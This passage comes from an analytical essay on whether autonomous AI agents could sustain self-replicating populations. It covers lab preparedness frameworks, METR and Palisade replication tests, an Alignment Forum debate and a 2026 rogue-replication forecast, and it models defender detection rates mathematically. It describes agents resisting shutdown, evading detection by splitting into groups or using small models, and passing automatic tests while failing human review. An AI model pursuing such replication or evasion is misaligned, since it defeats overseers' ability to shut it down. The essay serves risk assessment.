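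OpenAI tracks a risk only if there is a plausible route to severe harm, the relevant ability can be measured, and people couldn't already bring about the outcome without advanced AI. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that its account of how replication could cause such harm wasn't mature enough, and listed tracking replication as a possible later step. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it was developing threat models and tests for its research categories.

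OpenAI also defines the ability strictly. The model must survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must do this without using abilities from the tracked categories, so OpenAI would probably treat agents that spread by breaking into computers as a cybersecurity risk. A population that paid its rent and replaced its losses without causing severe harm wouldn't meet the definition. It might still meet the broader definition in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which counts being unable to reliably shut down a model as a loss of control.

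Reaching Anthropic's 2023 mark would not have shown that a model could sustain a population, and OpenAI's 2025 definition includes more than a population would need to sustain itself. The companies' demotions of replication are therefore weak evidence that it is too difficult. Anthropic changed its view of which protections the ability required, and OpenAI was unsure how it would lead to severe harm.

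### Is 50% too low a standard?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, objects that METR's best-known graph shows the length of tasks that models complete only half the time. He is right that for many jobs this is a poor measure of usefulness. An agent that loses $500 each time it fails at a $50 job needs a success rate of about 91% to break even, so its 50% horizon would greatly overstate the range of work it could do to support itself.

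The objection is much weaker for copying. An agent that gets ten attempts needs a success rate just above 10%, so a 50% standard would be unnecessarily strict for it. METR's 50% doesn't match the requirements of either activity. Judging a population would require separate estimates of how often its agents can make copies, earn money and avoid fatal mistakes.

Automatic scoring can also make agents look more capable than they are. When METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. This problem matters more when an agent has to satisfy customers or avoid suspicion than when it copies itself. An agent can test a copy well by running it, but it may not learn that it has failed a customer or aroused suspicion until someone closes its account.

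### Weak targets and conspicuous transfers

Security specialists object that replication experiments such as Palisade's use weak targets, so the success rates don't measure how agents would do against a well-run company. Easy targets are still useful to evaluators, because a model that fails against them is unlikely to succeed against harder ones. Once models start to succeed, evaluators lose that reassurance and need harder targets. AISI has named complete replication tests in realistic security environments as an important next step.

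Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for automated research. In February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Arguments that a model lacks an ability get weaker as models improve, even if nobody has shown that the model has it.

Another objection is that copying a large model is conspicuous, because an agent has to move a hundred gigabytes or more. The reproduction number gives a way to test how much this matters. Suppose defenders notice a share *x* of otherwise successful transfers, and each time they remove both the new copy and its parent. The formula *R* = *p*/*d* then becomes

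$$R = \frac{p(1-x)}{d + px}.$$

For the low-risk agent from earlier, with *p* = 6% and *d* = 3%, *R* falls from 2 to 1 when defenders catch a quarter of the transfers. So defenders could stop a population even if they missed most of its transfers. They would have to catch half if the agent had no other fatal failures, or if they removed only the new copy.

Smaller models weaken this objection. A model with nine billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in half a byte, and the agents that differ only in their text files need to move almost nothing. That removes one way of catching those agents, but they depend on a company that can shut them down by refusing to serve them.

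### Would such agents always be on the run?

In a 2024 discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the commenter who recalled that ARA began as a benchmark also argued more broadly against treating replication as a major threat. He argued that self-replicating agents would live on the fringes of society, constantly fighting attempts to detect them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums of money, they would have to deceive law enforcement as well. He thought a superintelligent system could do all this, but among systems near human level, he was more concerned about the models people deliberately put to work in important institutions.

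Some replies questioned whether anyone would fight the agents very hard. One participant knew of no law in any country against autonomous AI systems and pointed out that shutting them down everywhere would need cooperation from dozens of countries. If the agents behaved like small businesses and caused no obvious harm, governments might not bother to act. The participant put the chance of a very cautious response, including hunting down all such agents, at about 60%.

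One person replied that the agents could perhaps draw on vast amounts of skilled labour. The original commenter answered that more labour would make them easier to detect, and that payments for computing are relatively easy to block. Another participant argued that roughly human-level agents could survive even a determined effort to stop them if they split into dozens or hundreds of separate groups with different security practices, so that fewer failures would share a cause. He didn't claim that they could obtain a large share of the world's processors, or that these skills alone would let them do significant damage.

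Evaluators and skeptics agreed more than it might seem, because a population can survive without being powerful. It lasts if it replaces its members at least as fast as it loses them, and an obscure population could do that without keeping up with leading models. Keeping up mainly affects how much harm the agents could do, so a skeptic who considers them harmless hasn't shown that they would die out.

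A population that falls behind could still die out if defenders use newer models to protect their machines. If this halved the low-risk agent's success rate every six months, its *R* would fall from 2 to 1 in the first six months, and the population would then shrink unless the agents became more capable.

Agents might not have to improve their models themselves. One reply in 2024 predicted that open-source developers would keep finding ways to make models smaller and easier to run, and agents could adopt the results. Later developments support this reply. By 2026 open models could copy themselves in Palisade's tests, and agents that call a company's model can switch to a newer one without changing their own files. But defenders can use the same models, usually with more computing power, so it's unclear whether better models would help agents or defenders more.

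The participants also disagreed about what would happen if governments slowed AI development. The agents might then catch up, and one participant estimated that quite powerful AI systems loose in the world could make a slowdown 20% less likely to work. The original commenter replied that a world able to restrain its AI companies could also suppress the agents. But agents could be harder to suppress than companies, which have offices and employees that a government can find. Even so, a government that monitored large purchases of computing power would make it harder for both companies and agents to grow.

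In the same discussion, a supporter of replication tests defended them as a rough limit on danger, because a model that can't survive on its own lacks most of the ways it could directly cause a disaster. The original commenter agreed, but only because replication is a low bar. Renting computers is easy compared with the expert hacking that more serious threats involve. Anthropic gave a similar reason a few months later when it turned its threshold into a checkpoint. With a bar this low, a model's failure helps rule out danger, but a pass is much less informative about how dangerous the model is.

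### A forecast for November 2026

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a scenario in which the agents win the early part of this contest. It is a variation on *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress by other authors. Someone releases a sufficiently capable open model in mid-2026, and people launch copies of it, often with some money and instructions to earn more. Governments respond too slowly, and about 100,000 agents are running by November. About 70% focus on making money, 20% on cyberwarfare, 7% on miscellaneous goals and 3% on destruction.

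This requires fast growth but not very reliable agents. If a hundred agents were running in early July, their number would have to double about every twelve days to reach 100,000 by early November. The low-risk agent, which fails at 94% of its attempts, could grow that fast with about two attempts a day. But defenders could have stopped the growth by removing an extra 6% of the population each day, so the forecast depends heavily on the assumption that defenders start late.

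The studies published by the autumn of 2026 document nothing on this scale. The Toronto agents made about 20 copies per run, and Anthropic's October study still treated autonomous replication by small models as a prediction. These studies can't rule out a hidden population, but one like that in Ånestrand's scenario would be hard to overlook, because about 3,000 of its agents have destructive goals and governments around the world have formed teams to hunt them.

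The forecast missed its date, but that doesn't show which of its assumptions was wrong. Open models can now replicate under favourable conditions, so the scenario was partly right about capability. Perhaps few people have tried to launch such agents, or the agents can't earn enough, or they lose machines too quickly. The missed date therefore doesn't show that *R* would be below 1 if someone made a serious attempt.

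Reaching 100,000 agents wouldn't have proved that the population sustained itself either, because people and governments launch many of the agents in the scenario. At *R* = 0.9, each founder's line contains ten agents on average before it dies out, so 10,000 launches would eventually produce 100,000 agents, though not all at once. To prove it, one would have to see the population replace its losses after people stopped adding to it.

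### Facts and choices

Skeptics tend to assume that an agent that makes a mistake loses its machine, money or access, while people who emphasise retries tend to assume that it loses only a little time. Experiments could settle much of this disagreement by measuring the rate of fatal failures.

Testers could also measure how often copies fail for the same reason. If copies usually do, the skeptic's pessimism may be justified even when the average score is high. A low average gives less assurance that the population would fail to sustain itself when the copies' failures are mostly independent.

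How quickly defenders respond may matter as much as anything the agents do, because a growing population can become too large for a fixed-size team of defenders to handle within weeks. No replication experiment has yet included such a team.

Even complete agreement about the evidence would leave a choice about which error to risk. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of missing a real danger, and *π* the probability that a model could sustain a population. Treating the model as dangerous has the lower expected cost if

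$$\pi > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

An evaluator who thinks a miss would be twenty times as bad as a false alarm should act once the probability passes about 5%, while a forecaster who considers both errors equally bad would wait until it passed 50%.

People with identical beliefs can set different requirements because they want different degrees of certainty. Suppose they all think that the success rate a population needs is equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 50%. An evaluator will treat any model above 1% as dangerous, because there is a one-in-three chance that it succeeds often enough to sustain a population. A forecaster will set the requirement at 10%, above which a model is more likely than not to succeed often enough. A skeptic who wants to be 95% sure that a model could sustain a population will require 50%. If experiments showed that the true requirement was 10%, all three would adopt that figure,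 though they might still disagree about how much testing it takes to show that a model has reached it.
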